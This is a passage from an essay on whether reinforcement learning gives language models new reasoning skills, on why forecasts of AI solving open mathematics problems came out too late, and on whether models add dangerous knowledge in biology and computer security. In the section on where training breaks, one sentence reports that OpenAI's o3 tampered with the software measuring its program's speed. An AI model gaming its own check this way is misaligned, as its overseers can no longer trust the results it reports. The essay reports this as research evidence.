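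Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on competition mathematics. The share of training problems it solved in one try rose from 9.9 to 42.5 per cent, but the share it solved at least once in 256 tries fell from 67.2 to 64.3 per cent. In other models, and in programming and problems with pictures, the trained model was also ahead with few tries, but the starting model caught up or overtook it with many.

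An example shows how both numbers can be right. Suppose a model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero. The average chance of solving a problem in one try rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries falls from 96 to 50 per cent.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain much of the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the starting model's correct answers to 25 school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the problems. On a contest with 30 questions, the starting model solved 23 given enough tries, while the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

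This is good evidence about the training methods of early 2025, but "already in the starting model" can be defined too broadly. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even a program that picks words at random would find a correct solution in an astronomically large number of tries. A solution with a probability of one in a trillion is in the model only in the sense that an unproved theorem is in the axioms. The phrase should cover only solutions that the model would produce in a practical number of tries.

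### Replies from longer training and new puzzles

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) by training a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed no matter how many tries it got. Yue and colleagues had trained for at most 450 steps in the run described above, which may explain part of the difference. But nobody can say exactly what such a model had seen beforehand, so it is hard to tell whether it learned a new method or got better at using one it already had but rarely used.

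Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tried to avoid this problem with puzzles from Manufactoria, an old online game in which players build factories that sort robots. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles in it. The small model Qwen3-4B solved none of one family of puzzles in 128 tries, and ordinary training with pass-or-fail marks did not help. They then gave the model partial credit for each test its factory passed, before switching to pass-or-fail marks. The model still solved less than 1 per cent of the puzzles for about 450 steps, then rapidly improved to nearly 100 per cent. This design can show that a model learned to do something it practically never did before, but not that every element of the solution was new.

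In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model several functions, such as f and g, that transform strings of letters, but held back combinations such as g(f(x)). Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions taught the model to combine them, and this carried over to longer combinations and to a different task whose basic operations it already knew. Training it to predict the same data word by word had no such effect. Yuan and colleagues report online that reinforcement learning on single functions alone was not enough either. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practice on combined tasks improves the single skills, while practice on single skills may not be enough for the combinations.

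Yet making single steps more reliable can alone have a large effect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five independent steps. A model that gets each step right 30 per cent of the time solves the whole problem about 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). At 70 per cent per step, it solves the problem about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). With 16 tries, this improvement raises the chance of at least one solution from about 4 to about 95 per cent. Someone who tested the model with 16 tries before and after would probably conclude that it had gained a new ability, when it had only become more accurate at each step. Wang and colleagues trained models only on single steps of invented kinds of algebra, and found that the reliability of those steps was a good predictor of success on longer problems.

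### What happens inside the training

In July 2026, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe reported an experiment in which they could check every step (*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*). They trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce a long string to a single letter, with a verifier that checked only the layout and the final letter. On the two hardest levels, the model solved nothing in 1,024 tries before reinforcement learning, but solved problems within 16 tries afterward.

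It did this with shortcuts. If one rule turns *ae* into *c* and another turns *bc* into *a*, the model could learn to turn *bae* straight into *a*. Many other shortcuts would have been invalid, and the verifier would not have detected them. A model that only imitated its own successful answers learned many of these, because it copied the invalid steps along with the valid ones. Reinforcement learning also used the failed answers, making steps that often appeared in them less likely.

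The hard problems were difficult because their ordinary solutions were too long for the space the model had, so the starting model might have solved some of them with more room. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can build new methods than that it can make impossible problems solvable. Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar shortcuts when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. The model also used one valid shortcut that its training had never demonstrated or required.

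Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, saw no new methods. They taught small models to solve arithmetic problems forwards from the starting number, backwards from the result, or both ways. After reinforcement learning on harder problems, models taught one method scored about 50 to 60 per cent. Models taught both reached at least 95 per cent, mainly by learning which method suited which problem. However, each method already solved one type of problem well, so these models had less to gain from a new one than the models that had run out of space.

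*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025), a controlled study, suggests why results differ so much. A tiny model first learned to solve problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. Further practice on these problems made it more reliable, but did not increase the number it could solve at least once in 128 tries. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could already solve occasionally, did increase the number of longer problems it could solve. The contest mathematics that Yue and colleagues used resembles the shorter problems, since the models had probably seen a great deal of it.

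*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) showed how much reinforcement learning depends on those occasional successes. Three small models learned two operations on strings of digits almost perfectly, but solved none of the test problems that combined them. Reinforcement learning did not improve two of the models, but it raised the third, Gemma, from zero to 48 per cent. Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had some successes to learn from, having solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. After 100 worked examples of combined problems, one of the models that had failed to improve could solve 6 per cent of the test problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45 per cent.

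The sceptics are right that training needs some initial success, but that success can be very rare and can consist of parts the model has seldom combined. For most users, the dispute matters less than it seems, because they see a model's first answer. Even in Yue and colleagues' results, the model's success rate on a single try more than quadrupled on the problems it practised on and nearly tripled on new ones.

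### Searching for programs

A system can also use a verifier without changing the model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of computer programs, runs them and scores the results. The company's language model, Gemini, then writes variations on the better programs, and the cycle repeats. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, four mathematicians tried it on 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight.

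That October, another group used AlphaEvolve to study the ways of ordering a deck of cards. Swapping cards turns one order into another, and a quantity called the d-invariant measures how complicated the network of orders between two given orders is. The group asked for pairs of orders with a large d-invariant. AlphaEvolve produced a program of about 50 lines, and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed that it shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. The group studied those cases and found that the networks formed hypercubes, which are cubes in more than three dimensions, a pattern mathematicians had not noticed in 50 years of working with these networks.

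Nobody had asked for hypercubes or built them in, and the score did not measure them. But it took people to recognize the structure, just as it had taken Lenat to recognize AM's lists as numbers.

### Where the loop breaks

The loop cannot start if every answer fails, because all the marks are then zero, each equals the average, and the training program has nothing to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved in 256 tries by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. They then gave the models about 20 worked solutions in each of three rounds, for problems at or just beyond the edge of what the models could solve, and chose the practice problems to match. The share rose by 9.8 points. The worked solutions came from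 a teacher, so this doesn't show what a model can discover alone, but it does show that a little help may be enough. Partial credit also got learning started on the Manufactoria puzzles.

A verifier can also reward the wrong thing. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program run faster, had tampered with the software that measured its speed. A verifier that checks only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Zhang, Neubig and Yue reduced this problem by rewarding valid steps as well. Proof checkers such as Lean examine every step, which makes cheating much harder, though someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

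Many tasks have no automatic verifier. *SARL* (2026) describes the success of reinforcement learning as largely tied to tasks with objective answers. A person can check the attempts instead. In October 2025 the mathematician Ernest Ryu spent about 12 hours over three days questioning ChatGPT about an open problem, keeping the correct steps from its failed proofs and giving them back to the model. Quanta Magazine reports that Ryu proved a simplified version this way and the full result a few days later. But a person can check perhaps a few dozen attempts in a day, while AlphaGo Zero played more than a million games. A day might not be long enough to judge even one business plan.

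### What to forecast from this

If a task has a fast verifier that is hard to cheat, and models occasionally succeed at it, it is reasonable to expect them to succeed much more often before long. The proofs of 2026 fit this forecast. A low score in one try is weak evidence against rapid progress on such a task, so a forecaster should also look at the score in 256 tries. A score of zero in 256 tries is a better reason for doubt, although partial credit or a few worked examples may raise that score.

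Progress on tasks that a computer can't check depends on how far skills carry over from tasks that it can, and the evidence is mixed. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had been trained on, but stayed weak on expressions with certain structures. In *OMEGA* (2025), a model trained on separate mathematical skills often failed to combine them, and its accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. These experiments used small models, and transfer may improve with size. For now, a forecaster who gives a five-year range for when AI will master a task that a computer can check should probably give a much wider range for a task that only people can judge.

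## Open problems in mathematics: what was forecast and what happened

Proof checkers such as Lean make mathematics well suited to learning by trial and checking. Mathematics is also a good test of the belief that machines only reproduce their inputs, because nobody can have put the solution to an unsolved problem into a machine. Between 2022 and 2025, several groups asked people to forecast when AI would solve hard mathematical problems, and many of the forecasters explained their answers.

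### Forecasts made between 2022 and 2025

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. Some were experts on AI, pandemics or other dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests.

Forecasters were asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. This happened in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given it a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. The penalty that developers use to train language models, −log₂ p, is 5.4 bits for the superforecasters' forecast and 3.5 bits for the experts', compared with 1 bit for a forecast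 of 50 per cent.

In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, "like a Millennium problem". Their median estimate was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. People had solved only one by 2024.

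Todd's paraphrase doesn't make clear which problems would count, but this hardly affects the verdict, because AI solved a famous open problem in May 2026 and a Millennium problem that September. A median of 2054 also doesn't mean that researchers ruled out earlier dates. In earlier rounds, each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers before combining the curves (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Someone whose curve reaches 50 per cent in 2054 may well have given a 10 per cent chance by 2030.

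Answers to such surveys also depend on the wording, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer was 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their combined answer was about 70 years later.

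The best record of forecasters' reasons comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts, including much-cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 of them answered a survey about science, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

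In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert put the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem at 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving more than 81 per cent by 2040 and another quarter less than 30 per cent.

A few people expected much faster progress. In July 2025, a small play-money market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave a 55 per cent chance that this would happen by the end of 2029. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that same month roughly what AI went on to do in mathematics. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

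### From the Olympiad to unpublished problems

Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. djbinder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that this put them level with the world's best high-school students. The problems were new to the models, but they could be solved with standard techniques, and the people who set them knew the answers.

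In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of the hundreds of open problems left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that tracks these problems, replied that the site lists a problem as open if Bloom doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found solutions that people had already published, and Weil deleted the post.

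The knowledge claim was right about this episode, even in its narrow sense, because people had already found all the answers. Finding forgotten papers was useful work, but it was no evidence that GPT-5 could solve an open problem. The episode also showed that problems are sometimes listed as unsolved only because the person who keeps the list hasn't seen the solution.

A group of mathematicians created a test called First Proof from problems that they or their colleagues had solved but not published, so models could not find the solutions in a paper. Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that AI solved roughly six to eight of the first ten problems, though nobody formally graded the solutions. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade four AI systems' work on a second set of ten problems. Seven of these problems received at least one correct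 solution. Some solutions were flawless and others were wrong. In one case, a model used a different strategy from the human one and impressed the referees.

Copying can't explain these results, but they are weaker than they look. The count is generous because it includes any problem that at least one of four systems solved, and the average system may have solved fewer than two of the ten. People had also already solved every problem with methods available at the time, so the test couldn't show whether AI would solve problems that people had failed to solve.

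### Where people had taken a wrong turn

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made 80 years earlier about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, each point has four others at that distance, which makes about two pairs per point. If the spacing shrinks to one fifth, each point has twelve. Four are five steps away along a grid line. The other eight are three steps in one direction and four in the other, which is the same distance because 3² + 4² = 5².

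Finer grids give more pairs per point, but that number grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any δ above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+δ) once n was large enough. To disprove this, the model had to find arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero and arbitrarily large n.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Johnson that the model was a general one and found the solution without human input. Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended it "without any hesitation". In *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence*, Kucharski quotes Gowers and argues that skill in mathematics won't carry over to questions that have no proof, such as what is fair.

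A few weeks earlier, an amateur with a subscription to GPT-5.4 Pro had solved a different Erdős problem, which turned out to be easier than people had assumed. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, said that the people who had looked at it "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". A model that only took a majority vote among its sources would have repeated the mistake, because they all shared it.

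In March 2025 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026.

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that it doesn't, because the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A proof checker confirmed the result.

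The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on a related proof with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a further claim that Buckmaster's sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, influenced the company's direction. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies any ties to the other research. The company says it had not seen the work, and that what Buckmaster typed into Codex in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

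The dispute over what information went into the machine is still open. If text from the sessions had reached the training data, the model might have stored part of the method. If OpenAI's staff had heard only that some approach looked promising, they could have pointed the agents towards it. Even a very short hint can save a lot of work, because picking one approach from a thousand takes about ten bits of information, less than it takes to write a single word. If neither happened, the agents found the method from published mathematics alone. OpenAI's records of the training data and the agents' instructions could probably settle this, but outsiders don't have them.

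The answer would affect how much credit the system deserves for originality. It would make little difference to LEAP's question, which also counts substantial assistance, because on either account AI agents did a great deal of the work of turning a method into a proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied heavily on AI. On 20 November they released a proof of a stronger result, that the speeds can become infinite without any outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

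### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. It had asked AGMAI, an independent group of nine mathematicians that includes Gowers, for advice on how to release them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI described 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Proofs for 42 per cent came with complete Lean versions. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14.

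The model tried about 4,000 problems and produced 372 results, a success rate of roughly one in eleven. It used an average of only three hours of ordinary computing on each result. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, although some people suspect that machines mainly find counterexamples, since a computer can search through far more cases than a person can.

People seem to have given the model very little for each problem. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026), Anderson, a mathematician at Ohio State University, describes how others can now do the same with models on sale to the public. They paste in the statement of an open problem, perhaps with the text of a relevant paper and a few words of encouragement, and wait an hour or two. But OpenAI published its instructions to the model for only ten of its results, so nobody outside the company can check the instructions for the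 rest. Even the barest instructions include something valuable, which is a mathematician's judgment that the problem is worth solving.

Mathematicians who recognized their own work in the proofs differed on how new the proofs seemed. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric shape with an object from another field, ergodic theory. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding this trick, and two papers that use or extend it, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer called these solutions "deeply creative" and remarked that mathematicians tend to have only a few tricks, which they use repeatedly.

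The model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for most of her career. The conjecture implies that for many problems, such as dividing a network in two while cutting as many links as possible, it is infeasible to improve even slightly on the best known approximation. The proof depends on a code, a way of writing information with so much redundancy that reading only a few symbols can reveal errors. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes text messages in which Moshkovitz called the code "completely new" and "bizarre", and said it was unlike the two that researchers in the field normally use. She also found the paper presenting the proof almost impossible to read without help from AI.

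These were first impressions. Aaronson wrote a day after the release, when hardly anybody had understood any of the proofs, and a code that looks alien at first may turn out to resemble known ones. There is better evidence that the models weren't just following expert opinion. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it had the right source of yes-or-no answers to consult. Most experts expected the answer to be no, but OpenAI's paper proves that it is yes.

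Later that month, AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that certain logic puzzles take exponentially longer to solve as they grow. Computer scientists had based many other results on this hypothesis.

### What was new in the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers occur. Mathematicians can estimate how many primes there are below a number *x*, and the error depends on a function that Bernhard Riemann studied in 1859, the zeta function. The zeros that matter, which are points where the function equals zero, all lie in a strip. One coordinate of each, called its real part, is between 0 and 1. If none of them has a real part above θ, the error in the estimate is at most roughly

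x^θ

Riemann conjectured that all these zeros are on the middle line of the strip, which would make θ equal to 1/2. For numbers up to 10¹⁶, the error would then be at most about 10⁸.

Before October 2026, nobody had proved that θ was below 1. OpenAI's release included a proof that it is at most 7/8, which allows an error of about 10¹⁴ in the same example. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari nevertheless called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", meaning the full Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Tim Santens had thought of such a result as science fiction. Combining existing methods was therefore enough to prove a result that specialists had considered hopeless.

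Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, and volunteers who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics confirmed it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces part of a letter in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude found the proof. The letter lets readers separate some of what the two started with from what they added.

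Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov. In 1969 Stepanov found a new way to prove a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how many solutions certain equations can have in a kind of clock arithmetic. The method works like this:

1. Build a polynomial that is zero at every solution of the equation.
2. Arrange for each of these zeros to be repeated at least *m* times, as the zero of (x − 3)² at 3 is repeated twice.
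3. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so the equation has at most *D/m* solutions.

For example, if the polynomial has degree 1,000 and each zero is repeated ten times, there are at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. This is one reason Stepanov's method did not carry over to the original hypothesis.

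Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified "toy" version of the problem, and he steered Claude towards a similar but fuller version. There they tried theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. A chain of lifts could stand in for the repeated zeros. Claude suggested using √*X* links for a sum over the primes up to *X*, or 1,000 links for primes up to a million. Alpöge describes this as one of tens of such steps, and writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him.

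Stepanov's method and theta lifts were known tools, and the analogy with the toy problem came from Alpöge. The length of the chain and many of the later steps came from Claude and were new. Alpöge's timeline of the work begins with OpenAI's 6 October announcement about Stepanov's method, so part of what went into this proof had come from another company's AI six weeks earlier.

This division of credit rests on the account of one person, who works for the company that makes Claude. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't show who thought of each step. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the full argument ran to more than 250,000 pages when Alpöge announced it. Others will therefore need time to judge which steps were new.

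Most mathematicians only recombine what other people have given them, which is also what a defender of the knowledge claim could say of Claude. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the one Millennium problem that people solved without AI, built on a method that Richard Hamilton had introduced 20 years earlier. If "only recombining" describes that proof too, forecasters can't use the description to predict which problems machines will fail to solve.

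Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released its own proof of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes the conjecture as a warm-up for the biggest open question in computer science. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For the table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products, but a shortcut gives the determinant in only a few thousand steps. The two proofs establish that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent.

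### Why the forecasts were too slow

Some people who gave low forecasts in LEAP's survey relied on a version of the belief that machines only reproduce their inputs. They wrote that Millennium problems need "deep conceptual breakthroughs" and that a pattern-matching system could not be creative enough. Several thought AI would need an entirely new architecture. One expert wrote that AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy.

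That last remark was a fair description of AI in September 2025 but a wrong guide to the next year. Models became much better, and known techniques went further than experts had assumed, as the proof about the zeta function's zeros showed. The call for a new architecture has also held up badly. In March 2025, Todd predicted that the existing sources of progress, such as larger training runs, reinforcement learning and more time to reason, would keep working until 2028, and so far they have.

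Forecasts were also low for reasons unrelated to imitation. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and many participants concluded that AI could hardly meet the 2027 deadline whatever it achieved. Some read "substantially assist" very strictly. The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) set a still higher bar, requiring both that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result. Its median of December 2035 is therefore partly a forecast of when a journal will publish. The Riemann proof might never meet the independence requirement, since Alpöge helped with it.

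Many participants also pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. If solutions keep arriving at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within *t* years is

chance = 1 − e^(−t/25)

Counting from September 2025, the historical rate gives 9 per cent by the end of 2027, 19 per cent by 2030 and 46 per cent by 2040. The median expert gave 10, 20 and 60 per cent. The first two figures are so close to the historical ones that many experts may have taken the historical rate and assumed that AI would contribute to whatever people solved next. That forecast requires no view on whether machines can be original, but it assumes that AI won't make solutions much more frequent.

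The more optimistic participants had noticed that mathematics is easy to check, and some had named Navier–Stokes as a problem that might suit AI. They also gave weight to the head of Google DeepMind's statement in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year and a half. OpenAI solved one first, about two months after that period ended. Sceptics had instead cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

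Todd also took part in LEAP, and gave a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027. In his review he calls this "woefully off". He says he had not expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, so quickly, and had thought there might be a larger gap between solving such problems and having "genuinely novel insights". This is unusually direct evidence that the belief shaped forecasts, because a forecaster who was more optimistic than most names it as part of his mistake.

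His first reason was probably at least as important. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. It reached 94 per cent by September 2026. He explains that in early 2025 he didn't know whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small gains at low scores. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 per cent in six months and keeps doubling at that rate, it will reach 64 per cent two years later, but someone who expects another two points every six months will predict 12 per cent.

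Misjudging the trend can explain mistakes about tasks that need no originality. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were also too pessimistic about AI performance on multiple-choice exams and questions about long texts. Across these two tasks, plus a competition mathematics test and the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, while experts gave them 24.6 per cent. Todd notes that superforecasters even underestimated AI companies' revenue growth. But the tournament's participants overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide and making cheap hydrogen, so they weren't pessimistic about every technology. Overall, individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

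However, people could accurately predict progress on problems with known answers. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI and expecting rapid progress, forecast FrontierMath scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecast was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. Hardly anyone used trends like that to forecast an early date for a famous proof. In November 2025, the Metaculus page *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) listed a median of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz reports that in July 2026, after the unit-distance result, forecasters still expected a proof in the 2040s, and that just before Alpöge's announcement they expected one in 2035.

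The forecasts stayed late even as the evidence changed, as one would expect if forecasters thought that success on solved problems was little evidence of an ability to solve open ones. This is only weak evidence that they thought so, because few people answered and many don't update their numbers. Forecasters could also have expected a long wait because the Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved for more than 160 years. The belief certainly misled some of them, since they gave it as their reason. But LEAP reports how common each reason was only in words such as "many" and "some", so nobody can say how much of the median's error came from the belief and how much from misreading the trend or trusting the historical rate.

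Even Claude made the mistake when asked how likely it was that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within a 40-day period. It answered 0.05 per cent and called any figure above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated.

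## Forecasts of danger: borrowed knowledge and borrowed goals

People also use the belief that machines only return their inputs to forecast how dangerous machines will be. One argument applies the knowledge claim to crime: a model that contains only published information seems to offer little to a criminal who can already use a library. Another extends the instruction claim from a machine's actions to its goals, and holds that a machine with only the goals people gave it seems unable to turn against them.

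### Knowledge that is already public

The simplest version of the first argument is that a language model learned from public text, so anything dangerous it can tell someone is already available. But someone would still have to find the right information and understand it. Tax law is public too, and people pay accountants to tell them which parts apply.

A better version compares what someone can do with a model to what someone can do with only a search engine. Researchers can measure this difference, which they call uplift.

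In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on work with viruses. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 with safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

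Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Experts and superforecasters had expected 27 per cent of those with models and 12 per cent of those without to succeed. Forecasters overestimated AI here, though they had underestimated it on open mathematical problems.

The trial doesn't prove that models add nothing. The group with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, though that difference could be due to chance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that even if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about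 a one in three chance of detecting it.

The internet group had access to the published knowledge, and nearly everyone in it still failed. Most participants probably lacked practical skill, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Someone who predicted little uplift for novices in 2025 was therefore roughly right, but the trial does not support basing that prediction on the claim that models only repeat public information. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skill, and about the much stronger models of late 2026.

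### Knowledge that nobody had published

Anthropic sets a higher risk threshold for models that could help people make novel chemical or biological weapons than for models that could help them make known ones. A model can reach the lower threshold without knowing anything unpublished, so the knowledge claim, even if true, offers no reassurance there. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

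In computer security, AI models already find flaws that nobody had published. The number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI, according to the technology site Clubic (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, November 2026). A flaw follows from a program's code, just as prime factors follow from a large number, but people can have the code without knowing about the flaw.

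Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, but if that share has stayed the same while the total has doubled, the number they exploit has doubled too. Defenders can use the same discoveries, though repairs take time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of AI discoveries, and 4,866 more that the company had reported to the software's maintainers.

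On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* gives no methods and describes no immediate threat to the public. No search engine could have returned the discovery, which Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

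A computer can often test a suspected software flaw in seconds by running the program, while a laboratory experiment in biology takes days and requires trained staff. Forecasters should therefore expect models to produce dangerous new knowledge sooner in computer security than in biology.

### Wiener and Samuel

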